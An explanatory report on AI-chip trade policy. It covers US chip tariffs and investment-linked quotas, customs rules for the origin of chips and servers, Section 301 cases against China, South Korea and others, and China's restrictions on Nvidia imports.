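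In November 2025 the United States said it intended to give South Korean chips terms no less favourable than those in any future agreement covering at least as much chip trade as South Korea's. An agreement with Taiwan is the obvious candidate, so Samsung and SK Hynix could ask for quotas similar to Taiwan's in return for their American projects. However, the United States reserved the right to decide whether another agreement covers enough chip trade to count.

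The promised lower rate on chips above the quota limits how much a company can lose by not building. UDN reports that, according to Taiwan's cabinet, these chips will face a tariff of at most 15 percent, with no ordinary duty on top, and less if the general American rate is lower. The Commerce Department has publicly promised only a "lower preferential" rate, without giving a number. In August 2025 Trump spoke of a chip tariff of about 100 percent. If Taiwan's account is right, a Taiwanese foundry that exceeded its quota would pay 15 percent even if the headline rate were 100 percent. For a $20,000 wafer, an extra wafer of quota would save the foundry $3,000 instead of $20,000. It is unclear from the published terms whether a Taiwanese company with no American project would also get the lower rate.

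### The proposals of August and September 2026

In late August Politico reported on a draft framework for chip tariffs, which Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* (2026) summarises. The duties could also apply to finished hardware such as data-centre servers, laptops and games consoles. Each company could import a set volume of chips duty-free, based on how much American capacity it committed to build. Officials were also considering rates and import caps that varied by country and by the size of each country's leading chipmakers, and might introduce the tariff in stages. People familiar with the talks cautioned that the plan could still change substantially.

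Asked on 2 September whether he favoured tying tariff relief to investment in American chipmaking, Lutnick told CNBC that this was "exactly right", according to The Korea Times. His rule was "if you build here, you don't pay". Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes the exemption as one for companies that "commit to" American manufacturing, which is a looser test because a company can commit quickly, before it has built anything. The Taiwan terms already give the larger quota to factories that are not finished.

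Extending the duty to servers would close a large gap, because most chips enter the United States inside other products. But it would also make the relief harder to administer, since a server may contain processors, memory and networking chips from half a dozen manufacturers, only some of which have American factories.

CCIA, the trade association that opposes a wider tariff, argues that higher costs and less predictable rules would make data centres harder to justify. White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that bringing chip manufacturing home remained a top priority for the president. The cost to data-centre owners would depend heavily on the size of the duty-free allowances, which the government has not published.

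On 26 November 2026 Taiwan's economics ministry said that the United States had not yet put forward the broader phase-two tariff on chips and their derivatives, UDN reports. Cheng said in May that she wanted Washington to confirm the preferential terms before imposing any tariff, and hoped the tariff would come "not too soon".

Until the tariff takes effect, a quota saves no money, because chips outside the narrow January bands already enter without a Section 232 chip duty. The threat of a tariff may still influence companies. By late May some Taiwanese companies had submitted plans for a first phase of investment, and Taiwan's cabinet had approved a programme to help finance them. The companies may have been preparing for the tariff or wanted American factories for other reasons, such as being near their customers.

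### Medicines, aluminium and cars

Lutnick named medicines as the model for chips. In September 2025 Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on branded medicines, exempting any company that had broken ground on an American plant or had one under construction. He then delayed the tariff while drug companies negotiated. Pfizer soon obtained a three-year reprieve in return for lowering its American prices and investing more in the country. Lutnick described the resulting policy as relief for companies that made their innovative medicines in America and accepted "most-favoured-nation" pricing, which ties American prices to those in other rich countries.

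Breaking ground is easy to check but a weak test, because a company could start work on one small plant and exempt all its imports from the tariff. The Taiwan quotas are better on this point because the relief grows with the size of the factory. Medicines are also simpler to exempt by company than AI chips are. The firm that owns a branded drug usually controls where it is made and who imports it, while for AI chips those decisions are split among several companies.

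In July 2026, the president signed a proclamation that cuts the tariff on primary aluminium, which is made from ore rather than recycled scrap, for companies that invest in expanding American smelters (Chen, 2026, *Trump offers tariff relief to aluminum producers investing in US smelters*). Officials can measure both a smelter's capacity and a company's imports in tonnes of much the same metal, so the exchange is easier to calculate than it would be for chips.

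The 2025 car tariffs offer a third model that is in some ways better. A company that assembles cars in the United States can offset part of its duty on imported parts, initially by an amount equal to 3.75 percent of the retail value of those cars. Because the relief depends on vehicles assembled, an unfinished factory earns none. This would suit carmakers with existing plants better than chipmakers, who need most of their relief before a factory opens. A chip scheme could give a modest allowance during construction and a larger one for actual output, the reverse of the Taiwan multiples.

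### Checking a promise

Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) describes the Taiwan relief as depending on "verified" growth in American capacity. The Commerce Department's summary does not identify who would verify that growth or who approves the construction period. Commerce is the most likely candidate, since under the CHIPS Act of 2022 it agreed to pay chipmakers' grants in instalments as they reached construction and production milestones.

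An auditor could easily confirm that a factory exists. Its capacity is harder to verify because it depends on the product. A complicated chip needs more passes through the same machines, so a factory that can process 20,000 wafers a month of one design may manage only 15,000 of another. The auditor could count the installed machines and compare the factory's records of wafers started and finished. Planned capacity is even harder to verify, since there is nothing to count yet and a company that wants a large quota has an incentive to overstate its plans. If the foundry in the earlier example announced 30,000 wafers a month and built capacity for only 20,000, it could import 75,000 a month during construction instead of 50,000.

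Factories are also often late for ordinary reasons. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory by about a year and blamed a shortage of skilled workers. Under the Taiwan terms, such a delay would add nothing to a company's duties as long as the approved construction period continued, and it might save the company money if making chips in Taiwan is cheaper. Once approval ends, the company immediately faces the full penalty, which is $150 million a month in the example, so whoever can extend the approval has great power over the company.

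The government might hesitate to use that power because the duty would raise costs for American customers and might take money away from an unfinished factory. A company that has spent $20 billion on a late project can reasonably expect an extension, which gives it less reason to hurry.

Trump suggested a different penalty in August 2025, when he said that if companies broke their promises to build, the government would add up their unpaid duties and charge them later. This is difficult under ordinary customs procedure because customs usually settles the final duty on a shipment within about a year and can rarely reopen the bill afterwards, while a broken promise may take three or four years to become obvious. The government would need a contract that required repayment, or a financial guarantee from the company in advance.

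The administration could also punish the company's home country. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion* reports that the November Section 301 proposal could raise the rate on Korean goods above 15 percent if Washington judges Korea's investments in the United States insufficient. That would be quick and require no factory audit, but it would also tax Korean exporters that never promised to build factories.

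Companies also have reason to doubt that the government will keep its side of the bargain. A factory begun in 2027 may open in 2030 under a different president, who could repeal the tariff. The company would then own an expensive American factory and compete against tariff-free imports from companies that never built one.

### Designers without factories

Nvidia designs chips and pays others to make them, so it would have to change its business to meet Lutnick's test by building a chip factory. The Taiwan quotas belong to Taiwanese companies that add capacity in the United States. For Nvidia's chips, that mainly means TSMC, but TSMC is often not the importer. The duty may fall on a server maker that bought the chips from Nvidia and assembled the server in Mexico. Taiwanese chip companies told UDN that they mostly ship to assemblers and leave customers further down the chain to work out the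 tariff cost.

One solution would be to let TSMC assign its quota to the importers of its customers' products, much as a manufacturer under the car scheme names the importers who may use its offset. But TSMC would then be distributing something valuable, since at a 15 percent tariff the right to import a $30,000 AI module duty-free is worth $4,500. Nvidia, which buys more than half of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, could insist on a large share, while a startup that designs a rival chip might get none and pay the full duty.

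The government could instead give relief to chip designers, in proportion to the wafers they buy from American factories. Nvidia would have a direct reason to order from Arizona, and TSMC would have a reason to expand there. Officials would have to prevent double counting, since TSMC, Nvidia and a cloud company could all claim the same wafer as their contribution to American production.

Tariff relief based on dollar amounts would be the easiest kind for chip designers to obtain and the hardest to judge. In April 2025 Nvidia said it planned to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years, with TSMC and other manufacturers. That figure is the value of the products, so it does not show how much Nvidia would spend on factories or how many wafers those factories would add.

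Memory complicates these schemes. An Nvidia module may contain a TSMC die and high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, and TSMC's quota might not cover the Korean memory. If the duty applied to the whole module, the importer would need a rule that the die's exemption covers everything in the package, or a way to divide the module's value between TSMC and SK Hynix.

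## Which country does an AI chip come from in customs law?

The 25 percent tariff of January 2026 applies to goods "of all countries", so an importer pays the same rate on a server from Mexico as on one from Taiwan. Phase two would probably depend on origin, because the United States has promised different terms to the European Union, Taiwan and others. To apply those terms, customs officers must decide where a product comes from, which is hard for an AI chip that has passed through factories in three countries. This section is current to late November 2026.

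### Substantial transformation

A good's country of origin is the country where customs law treats it as having been made. When factories in several countries work on a good, US officials assign it to the last country where it underwent a "substantial transformation", meaning that it emerged with a new name, character or use. Congress has written an origin rule only for textiles and clothing, so the test for other goods comes from the courts. The Supreme Court applied an early version in 1908, when it held that imported corks were still corks after a brewer had cleaned and coated them.

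The substantial transformation test has no fixed threshold, so officials weigh all the facts. Judges have been reluctant to find a transformation when workers only assemble parts whose use was already settled. An importer who wants certainty can describe the manufacturing process in a letter to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and ask for a ruling. Each ruling applies only to the product and facts described, so existing rulings are a good but not certain guide to how CBP would treat other AI chips.

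### Loose chips: the wafer factory decides

In 1980 customs officials decided that a die became an integrated circuit when workers attached it to its package, wired it and sealed it, because it had no functional use before then. They cited that decision for decades. Under that reasoning, customs would treat a die made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan as a product of Taiwan.

Recent rulings tend to place a chip's origin where its wafer was made. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024) concerned 3PEAK, which designed its chips in China, bought wafers from foundries in Japan or Taiwan, and had the chips packaged in China. The agency decided that the chips came from Japan or Taiwan, so they avoided the extra duty on Chinese goods. It considered the packaging minor because the dies could already do everything they were designed to do when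 they left the foundry. The agency saw this as consistent with its approach in 1980, when it had also looked for the step that made the circuit work.

CBP reached the same result for an American foundry in *The country of origin of radio frequency (RF) front-end-modules* (2025). GlobalFoundries made the wafers in the United States and sent them to China for packaging, but CBP still treated the finished chips as American.

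A ruling for AMD is more relevant to AI chips, because AMD's Ryzen and EPYC processors combine several dies in one package. According to CBP's *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits* (2025), AMD's wafers come from the United States or Taiwan, and packaging takes place in China, Malaysia or Taiwan, depending on capacity. CBP again ignored the packaging when determining origin, so two processors with the same model name can have different origins. The ruling doesn't settle the origin of a package that contains both American and Taiwanese dies.

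CBP does not always choose the country where the wafer was made. In *The country of origin of an integrated circuit* (2025), it considered an Analog Devices chip whose wafer left Singapore without some essential circuitry, and chose Taiwan, where later work completed the circuitry. A company that packages AI chips could similarly argue that they come from the country where they are packaged, since a Blackwell die is of little use until packaging connects it to high-bandwidth memory. None of these rulings covers such a chip, but the argument would probably fail. AMD's processor dies also depend on a second die to reach their memory, and CBP did not count joining them as a transformation.

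### China's 2025 notice

China also bases a chip's origin on the location of the wafer factory. On 11 April 2025, as Beijing raised its tariff on American goods to 125 percent, the China Semiconductor Industry Association sent its members an "urgent notice" telling them to declare that location as the origin of a chip, "whether packaged or unpackaged", according to InnovationAus' *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China's tariffs*.

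The notice came from a state-backed trade association, not from China's customs agency. An English version in *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025) presents it as a recommendation based on customs regulations. Under those regulations, origin depends on whether processing changes the first four digits of the tariff code. A loose die and a packaged chip both fall under heading 8542, so packaging does not change a chip's origin. Recent American rulings reach the same result with a less mechanical test.

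The notice seems to have tightened origin checks. TMTPost's *China Introduces New Rules on Chip Origin Certification* (2025) quotes a description of earlier checks as less strict and often based on product labels. Trivium China's *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips* explains that a chip designed by an American company and made by a Taiwanese foundry escaped the 125 percent tariff, while chips that Intel or Texas Instruments made in American factories did not. An AI chip whose die was made in Arizona would also count as American, even if TSMC packaged it in Taiwan.

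### Boards and servers: soldering decides

A chip's origin stops mattering once it is soldered to a board. In *The country of origin of a graphics card* (2022), CBP considered an Nvidia GeForce card assembled in China from 441 components. The importer, PNY, argued that the card was Taiwanese because the graphics chip was its dominant and most valuable part. CBP disagreed because soldering the components into a circuit had turned all of them, including the graphics chip, into a new Chinese product. Testing and programming the card in Taiwan would not have changed that, so PNY owed the extra duty on Chinese goods.

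Installing finished compute trays in a rack is not enough to change their country of origin. In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, an AI server with 18 compute trays, each holding four AI chips and two ordinary processors. The trays came from Taiwan, and workers in Mexico added the rack, cooling, power supply, network switch and cables. The ruling, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), treats the server as Taiwanese because the trays do the processing and the work in Mexico did not transform them.

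The same ruling lets the server enter as a North American good under the regional trade agreement, which has a special list that includes digital processing units. The server is therefore Taiwanese for some duties and North American for others. North American status is worth little, since the ordinary US duty on servers is already zero and the agreement gives no relief from the chip tariff.

### A die that leaves Arizona and comes back

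Suppose TSMC makes H200 dies in Arizona and packages them in Taiwan. A contractor in Mexico solders eight of the chips onto boards and builds them into a server. A US bank buys the server for a 20-megawatt data centre, which is too small for the data-centre exemption. Suppose also that no other exemption applies. The prices are illustrative, and the table leaves out sales taxes and any country-by-country duties.

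| Crossing | Goods and value | Origin under US rules | Customs duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona to Taiwan | Wafers, at $400 per die | United States | None. The US Constitution forbids export taxes, and Taiwan's duty on chips is zero under the Information Technology Agreement |
| Taiwan to Mexico | Packaged chips, at $30,000 each | United States | Normally none. Mexico is outside that agreement but generally admits integrated circuits duty-free |
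| Mexico to the United States | Server, $300,000 | Mexico | Ordinary duty of zero, plus a Section 232 duty of 25 percent on the full $300,000, or $75,000 |

The $75,000 would fall to zero with Blackwell chips, which are outside the tariff's performance bands. Country-by-country duties might add little. According to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*, the Section 301 tariffs proposed in November 2026 would exempt servers that come from most of the countries they cover, but technology from China would face an additional duty of up to 10 percent. If the contractor had soldered the boards in China and only racked them in Mexico, the server would probably count as Chinese, and the importer could owe up to another $30,000.

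US law lets American goods return duty-free if nobody has improved them abroad. Packaging counts as an improvement, so this rule gives almost no relief for an American die packaged abroad. A better option is a provision in chapter 98 of the tariff schedule for goods assembled abroad from American components, which lets the importer subtract the components' value before calculating the duty. The Federal Register text of the proclamation allows importers to use this provision for the chip tariff.

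To qualify, a component must leave the United States ready for assembly without further fabrication. U.S. Customs and Border Protection cites an example from its regulations in which a wafer already scored in the United States counts as a finished component, and breaking it into dies abroad is part of assembly. Whether a wafer made in Arizona qualifies would depend on what work remains after export. Thinning it or adding metal contacts in Taiwan might count as further fabrication.

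If the dies did qualify, the importer would subtract eight times $400, or $3,200, and the duty would fall from $75,000 to $74,200. The saving is about 1 percent because the foundry's price for the die is a small part of what the buyer pays. The rest goes to memory, packaging, other hardware and the designer's margin.

Where the chips are soldered onto boards matters far more. If the packaged chips went straight from Taiwan to a board factory in Texas, they would enter under the code for integrated circuits, which the January tariff doesn't cover. The importer would save the whole $75,000, whether or not the dies came from Taiwan.

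### Why a duty on bare chips would miss most of them

Most AI chips enter the United States on boards or in servers, because most factories that make these are abroad. Customs then uses the code of the larger article. In *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025), CBP classified a graphics processor in its own external case as a computer part, under 8473.30. The GB300 server falls under 8471.50, so a duty on heading 8542 would not apply to either product.

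CSIS estimates that in 2025 servers made up about 72 percent of the value of US imports of graphics processors, the category that includes Nvidia's AI chips. A duty on bare chips alone would miss these servers. It would also penalise American assembly, because a server maker in Texas would pay the duty on every imported chip while a competitor in Mexico could ship complete servers to the US duty-free.

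Section 232 avoids this problem because the president can tax servers as derivative products. Taxing a whole AI server rather than just the chips inside makes only a modest difference, because chips account for up to 87 percent of its value, according to CSIS. At that share, a 25 percent duty on a $300,000 server would be $75,000 on the whole machine or $65,250 on the chips. The choice matters much more for ordinary goods. For an $800 washing machine with $20 of chips, the same duty would be $200 on the whole machine or $5 on the chips.

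### Taxing the chip content

In September 2025 the Commerce Department was considering a tariff on foreign electronics, set as a percentage of the estimated value of the chips in them, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump mulls tariffs on foreign electronics based on number of chips* (2025). Asia Financial's *US Ponders Tariff to Cut 'Over-Reliance on Top Chips From Taiwan'* reports that the rates under discussion were 25 percent in general and 15 percent for electronics from Japan and the European Union. The government has not adopted the plan, but in August 2026 officials were again considering duties on finished goods.

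Such a duty would be a fairer way to tax washing machines, but someone would have to identify and value the chips in each product. Besides its processors, a GB300 server contains memory, networking chips and many small components that control power. The importer may have bought complete boards and never seen separate prices for these parts. Customs could instead assume that chips make up a fixed share of the value of goods under each tariff code. That would be simple to administer, but a server full of AI chips and a basic server can fall under the same code, so the assumed share would be wrong for at least one of them.

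Origin is even harder to settle. If the lower rate depends on where the device comes from, a server soldered in Japan with Taiwanese chips would be tariffed at 15 percent, and one soldered in Mexico with the same chips at 25 percent. Japan would gain assembly work, but TSMC would have no new reason to leave Taiwan. If the rate depends on where each chip comes from, importers need production records from the foundry, because the AMD ruling shows that a chip's model name doesn't reveal its origin.

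The government would also have to decide how much of a chip's value to exempt when its die is American. In the Arizona example, exempting only the die's own value would save the importer $800. But under CBP's recent rulings, the whole packaged chip would probably count as American, including its Korean memory and Taiwanese packaging. Exempting all eight chips would remove $240,000 from the taxable value and save $60,000, which would make Arizona wafers very attractive.

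### Companies move the step that counts

A company can avoid a duty by moving only the production step that determines a chip's country of origin and leaving the other steps where they are cheapest.

| Measure | Step that counts | What a company can move to avoid the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on loose chips from one country | Wafer fabrication | Wafer production, to any other country |
| Duty on boards from one country | Soldering | Board assembly, to any other country |
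| January 2026 chip tariff | Soldering, because loose chips are outside its codes | Board assembly, to the United States |
| Chip-content duty that exempts American chips | Wafer fabrication | Wafer production, to the United States |
| Quotas promised to Taiwanese companies | New US chip capacity | Enough production to earn the quota |

Soldering is much easier to move than wafer fabrication. CSIS expects a duty on finished products but not on chips to encourage companies to build servers in the United States, although even server production would take several years to reach scale. A country could gain a large server industry this way and still import all the AI chips that go into the servers.

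The middle column omits packaging, although the United States still does little of it. Under CBP's recent rulings, TSMC could indefinitely send dies made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging without changing their origin. If the administration wants packaging to move to the United States as well, it will have to write that into the tariff, for example by giving relief only to chips both fabricated and packaged there.

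## How are trade measures used against, and by, other chip-producing countries?

The United States taxes certain AI chips from every country, and it has also targeted specific chip-producing countries under Section 301, its law against unfair foreign trade practices. In December 2025 it created an extra duty on Chinese chips, with the rate set at zero until June 2027. In November 2026 it proposed tariffs on 14 economies, several of which it accuses of building too much chip capacity. China relies less on tariffs. It limits foreign AI chips mainly by instructing buyers and customs officers, and it publishes few of these instructions, so outsiders know of them mostly from news reports. This account covers events up to 2 December 2026.

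### The case against Chinese chips

The Biden administration opened the case in December 2024 over "legacy" chips, older kinds used in cars, medical devices and power grids. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) wrote at the time that China would have about half the world's capacity by 2029, according to *'Any chip fabricated in China'* (Cho, 2025). China declined to hold consultations. The Trump administration finished the investigation and announced the result on 23 December 2025.

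USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) relies heavily on Chinese planning documents. Over 25 years, national and local authorities issued more than 100 plans for the chip industry. The last published market-share targets were 56 percent of international sales and 80 percent of sales in China. USTR argues that companies have little freedom to ignore these plans, because the Communist Party influences them through personnel and company structures. It also lists the forms of state support for chipmakers: investment funds, barriers to foreign competitors, forced technology transfer, theft of intellectual property, and labour practices that hold down wages.

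USTR concludes from this that China is trying to displace foreign companies and that market forces do not restrain it. It adds that China has already exploited other countries' dependence on it by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers need. The evidence of intent is strong because China set the targets itself. The evidence of harm is weaker, since USTR describes lost sales and underinvestment in the American industry but does not give the figures for them that an antidumping case would have required.

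The remedy is an unusual duty that started at 0 percent and will rise on 23 June 2027 to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier. It comes on top of a 50 percent duty on Chinese chips from an older Section 301 case. The accounting firm EY (2025) thinks USTR chose zero to avoid upsetting the one-year trade truce the United States and China had just reached. The duty is still useful at zero because the investigation is complete and USTR can set the later rate with a month's notice. Zawya reports that China's embassy in Washington opposed any tariff.

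The case began with older chips, but the duty covers 18 tariff codes that include both older and newer ones. The codes range from raw polysilicon to processors and memory, so the duty would also apply to Huawei's AI chips. Samsung and SK Hynix also make memory chips in China, and under the recent customs rulings those chips would probably count as Chinese wherever the companies packaged them.

However, JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* points out that the duty does not apply to products that contain Chinese chips. At the March 2025 hearing, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had asked for a tariff on every Chinese-made chip inside a finished product, but USTR did not adopt this. An importer owes $1 under the existing duty on a $2 Chinese controller shipped on its own, but owes nothing for it under either Section 301 chip duty if it arrives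 inside a Vietnamese washing machine. Since most imported chips arrive inside other products, even a very high rate in 2027 would leave Chinese foundries most of their indirect route to American buyers.

### Fourteen economies accused of making too much

On 11 March 2026 USTR opened investigations into 16 economies over "structural excess capacity". According to The National Law Review, USTR defines this as capacity or production that government policy has created or sustained and that is persistently above what market conditions would support. On 25 November USTR (2026) found against 14 of them. It has not yet decided on Norway or Mexico, which assembles many of America's servers.

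The reports criticise the chip industries of China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan. The table gives the rates proposed for those five, using figures from The National Law Review, Mint and Asia Today's *U.S. proposes higher tariffs on South Korea over excess capacity*.

| Economy | Proposed rate | Rate if talks go badly or well |
|---|---|---|
| China | Up to 20 percent on most goods, up to 10 percent on technology | Up to 40 percent if talks fail |
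| South Korea | Up to 15 percent | Up to 25 percent if talks fail |
| Taiwan | Up to 15 percent | Up to 25 percent if talks fail |
| Japan | Up to 15 percent | Up to 20 percent if talks fail |
| Singapore | Up to 20 percent | 10 percent if talks succeed |

Most of these rates would add less than the stated amount, because importers subtract the forced-labour tariffs of July 2026. Importers already pay up to 12.5 percent on South Korean goods under the forced-labour action, so the new tariff would add at most 2.5 percentage points.

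The proposal would exempt chips, servers, storage and most chipmaking equipment for every economy except China, according to Mint. It would also exempt goods already subject to a Section 232 tariff, but that clause would not cover a rack of Blackwell chips from Taiwan, which is not subject to the January tariff. The rack would be exempt only through the list of exempt products, which USTR could shorten before the final decision.

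Chinese chips get no such exemption. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) explains that the older China tariffs would continue on top of the new ones. The importer of a $100 loose processor made in China owes $50 in tariffs today and could owe $60 if the proposal takes effect. If talks with Beijing fail and USTR chooses the 40 percent alternative, the total could reach $90, not counting whatever increase comes in June 2027.

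It seems odd to accuse a country of overproducing something and then exempt that product, and some observers think the purpose is bargaining. Shin Won-kyu of the Korea Economic Research Institute told The Korea Herald in July (*Why Korea faces another US tariff fight*) that the investigation could become a way to make South Korea carry out the investments it promised in the US. USTR has settled such cases before. Of the ten Section 301 investigations it completed between 2017 and July 2026, five led to enforcement and the others ended in negotiation, suspension or monitoring.

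*USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, 2026) argues that the tariffs will hurt American efforts to reduce overcapacity. This is plausible, partly because the United States wants Japan and South Korea to help it restrain Chinese overproduction but is now accusing them of overproduction too.

### South Korea's chip plants

USTR's South Korean report extends its idea of excess capacity to state support for new chip plants. Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $299 billion) towards a new cluster in the country's southwest with four chip plants in total, according to The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*. The government will help with power, water and land. USTR objects to that support and to tax breaks. It also claims that President Lee Jae Myung is "pressuring" chipmakers to keep expanding at home, Korea JoongAng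 Daily reports.

USTR warns that new South Korean plants could cause a glut of memory chips, saying that "oversupply could arrive as soon as the new capacity comes online". It also complains that concentrating memory production in one country could create a chokepoint after a natural disaster. These complaints are compatible, because cheap South Korean memory could discourage companies from building plants elsewhere.

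The first complaint is a forecast, though, and recent experience suggests the opposite. High-bandwidth memory was already scarce in 2025. South Korea's trade surplus with the United States reached $102.3 billion in the first ten months of 2026, more than double the total for 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now*. Jang Sang-sik of the Korea International Trade Association attributes the growth to American demand for AI chips. A company facing that demand might build new plants without any pressure from its president.

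USTR's best reply is that memory has a history of booms followed by gluts, and that state support makes companies slower to cut back. But as Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of chip engineering at Sangmyung University, points out in The Korea Times' *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity* (2026), plants take years to build, so any memory maker has to invest before it knows what demand will be. Lee also thinks Washington's real aim is more chip production in the United States, and advises Seoul to discuss additional American plants while going ahead with those at home.

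The South Korean government rejects the findings. A trade ministry official called many of the American arguments "illogical" and said that companies decide how much to invest. President Lee, however, defended the state's role at a press briefing on 29 November, saying, "We can't survive in the global economy unless governments step up." That is a reasonable defence of industrial policy, but it makes the ministry's argument harder to maintain.

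South Korea's government does not plan to change its chip policy and expects the tariff rate to stay at 15 percent, the ceiling set by last year's agreement. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said that the United States had promised before the announcement to respect that agreement. If the rate did rise to 25 percent and the exemptions survived, Samsung's memory chips would still avoid the tariff, and the increase would fall on exporters of other goods, even though the dispute is about chip plants.

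The Korea Times' *Gov't, industry to discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity* (2026) reports that a task force of officials and companies was due to meet on 1 December to look for errors in USTR's report. Written comments are due on 5 January 2027 and hearings start on 25 January. Mint gives 11 March as the deadline for a final decision, a year after the investigations began. USTR would normally impose the tariffs within 30 days of that decision, though it can sometimes take up to six months.

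### How China keeps foreign AI chips out

China's restrictions apply to the most advanced chips it can buy, while American duties on Chinese chips barely affect chips of that kind. The restrictions began with warnings. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The regulator mentioned proposals in the US Congress to require location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any "backdoor". In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for the Chinese market. Officials had reportedly concluded that domestic chips now matched the Nvidia models that American export rules allowed.

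Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had gone further with data centres, requiring new ones with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish whether the rule applied in every province. If it does, its effect would be large, because Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021.

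This rule helps Huawei and smaller designers such as Cambricon more than a tariff would. Under a 25 percent tariff, a data centre could still buy Nvidia chips if they were more than 25 percent better value, whereas under a ban it has to buy from a Chinese supplier even if the supplier's chip is much worse. Demand for domestic chips was already growing fast. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times its revenue a year earlier, though it grew from a very low base.

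China has also used customs enforcement against Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to look for Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, and had later widened the search to advanced chips smuggled in violation of US export controls. China was thus helping to enforce those controls, presumably because each smuggled chip also takes a sale from a Chinese designer.

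The H200 got similar treatment. In January 2026, as Washington opened a legal route for selling it to China, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted. Beijing approved some purchases later that month, but in November a large stock was reportedly still waiting in Hong Kong for import approval. Beijing has been less strict about the less powerful Nvidia graphics card that Chinese companies have ordered in bulk. Officials seem to adjust the limits according to what Chinese factories can supply, which would be harder with a published tariff.

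### Trade cases against American chips

China has also used ordinary trade law against a different part of the industry. On 13 September 2025, its commerce ministry opened an antidumping investigation into American analogue chips, which handle signals such as voltage and sound. The ministry said imports of the chips under investigation had risen 37 percent between 2022 and 2024 while their prices fell 52 percent. Texas Instruments and Analog Devices were among the companies with the most to lose.

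An antidumping duty on these chips would help Chinese analogue chipmakers, who compete mainly on price, but not Huawei's AI business. Under China's origin rule, even a much wider case would not cover Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan.

The same day, the ministry opened an "anti-discrimination" investigation into American chip policy as a whole, including tariffs and export controls. This case is better understood as preparation for retaliation. After the truce of late 2025, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, but it is unclear whether China has formally closed all of them.

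Another Chinese measure applies to chipmaking equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The rule is unpublished, and officials reportedly relax it for advanced production lines where no Chinese machine is good enough. It helps Chinese toolmakers but disadvantages chipmakers, who might otherwise have bought better foreign machines.

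### How many AI chips can China make?

Import limits bring Chinese chip designers customers, but sales still depend on how many chips the designers can get made. Huawei does not publish its output, so the figures for 2026 are plans and outside estimates. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. SemiAnalysis was more doubtful, because it expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips. Huawei could make additional chips with foreign memory it had stored.

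The 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 989.5 trillion for the H200. In raw computing speed:

600,000 × 780 ÷ 989.5 ≈ 473,000 H200 equivalents

If CNA's sources are right that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, Beijing was holding back more computing power than Huawei hoped to produce with the 910C in a year. If Huawei made 250,000 910Cs, their computing power would equal that of only about 197,000 H200s. These figures understate China's national production because they leave out Huawei's newer chips and those of other Chinese designers. They also ignore memory speed and software, where Nvidia has an advantage.

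The restrictions therefore hurt China's AI companies in the short run. A Chinese developer that cannot buy an H200 may have to wait for a Huawei chip or rent foreign computers. Beijing appears to accept this because Washington could stop Nvidia's sales at any time, and domestic designers need steady orders to fund better chips. The policy could still fail if memory production grows slowly, since more orders will not help a factory that is already short of parts.

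### Europe, Taiwan and Japan

The European Union has no chip tariff or import ban comparable to those of the United States and China. USTR's November report on the EU concerns cars, chemicals and medicines. Europe's most important trade measure for chip production is the Dutch control on exports. The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's advanced lithography machines and does not let the company sell the most advanced type to China. Japan has restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. These controls probably hold back Chinese AI chips more than any tariff does, because they limit how many advanced wafers SMIC can produce.

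A factory abroad can also give a foreign government power over European chips. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan, where the company finished most of the chips it made in Europe. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. The two governments eased their measures in November. A country that packages chips can stop them from leaving, even though customs officials may treat packaging as too minor to change a chip's origin.

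Taiwan uses export controls to keep its best factories at home. Since June 2025, its companies have needed permission to sell controlled goods to Huawei and SMIC. It also reviews TSMC's foreign investments, and officials said in late 2025 that the company's overseas plants should stay two generations behind its most advanced process in Taiwan. That policy conflicts with the American quotas, which reward TSMC for moving more of its production to Arizona.

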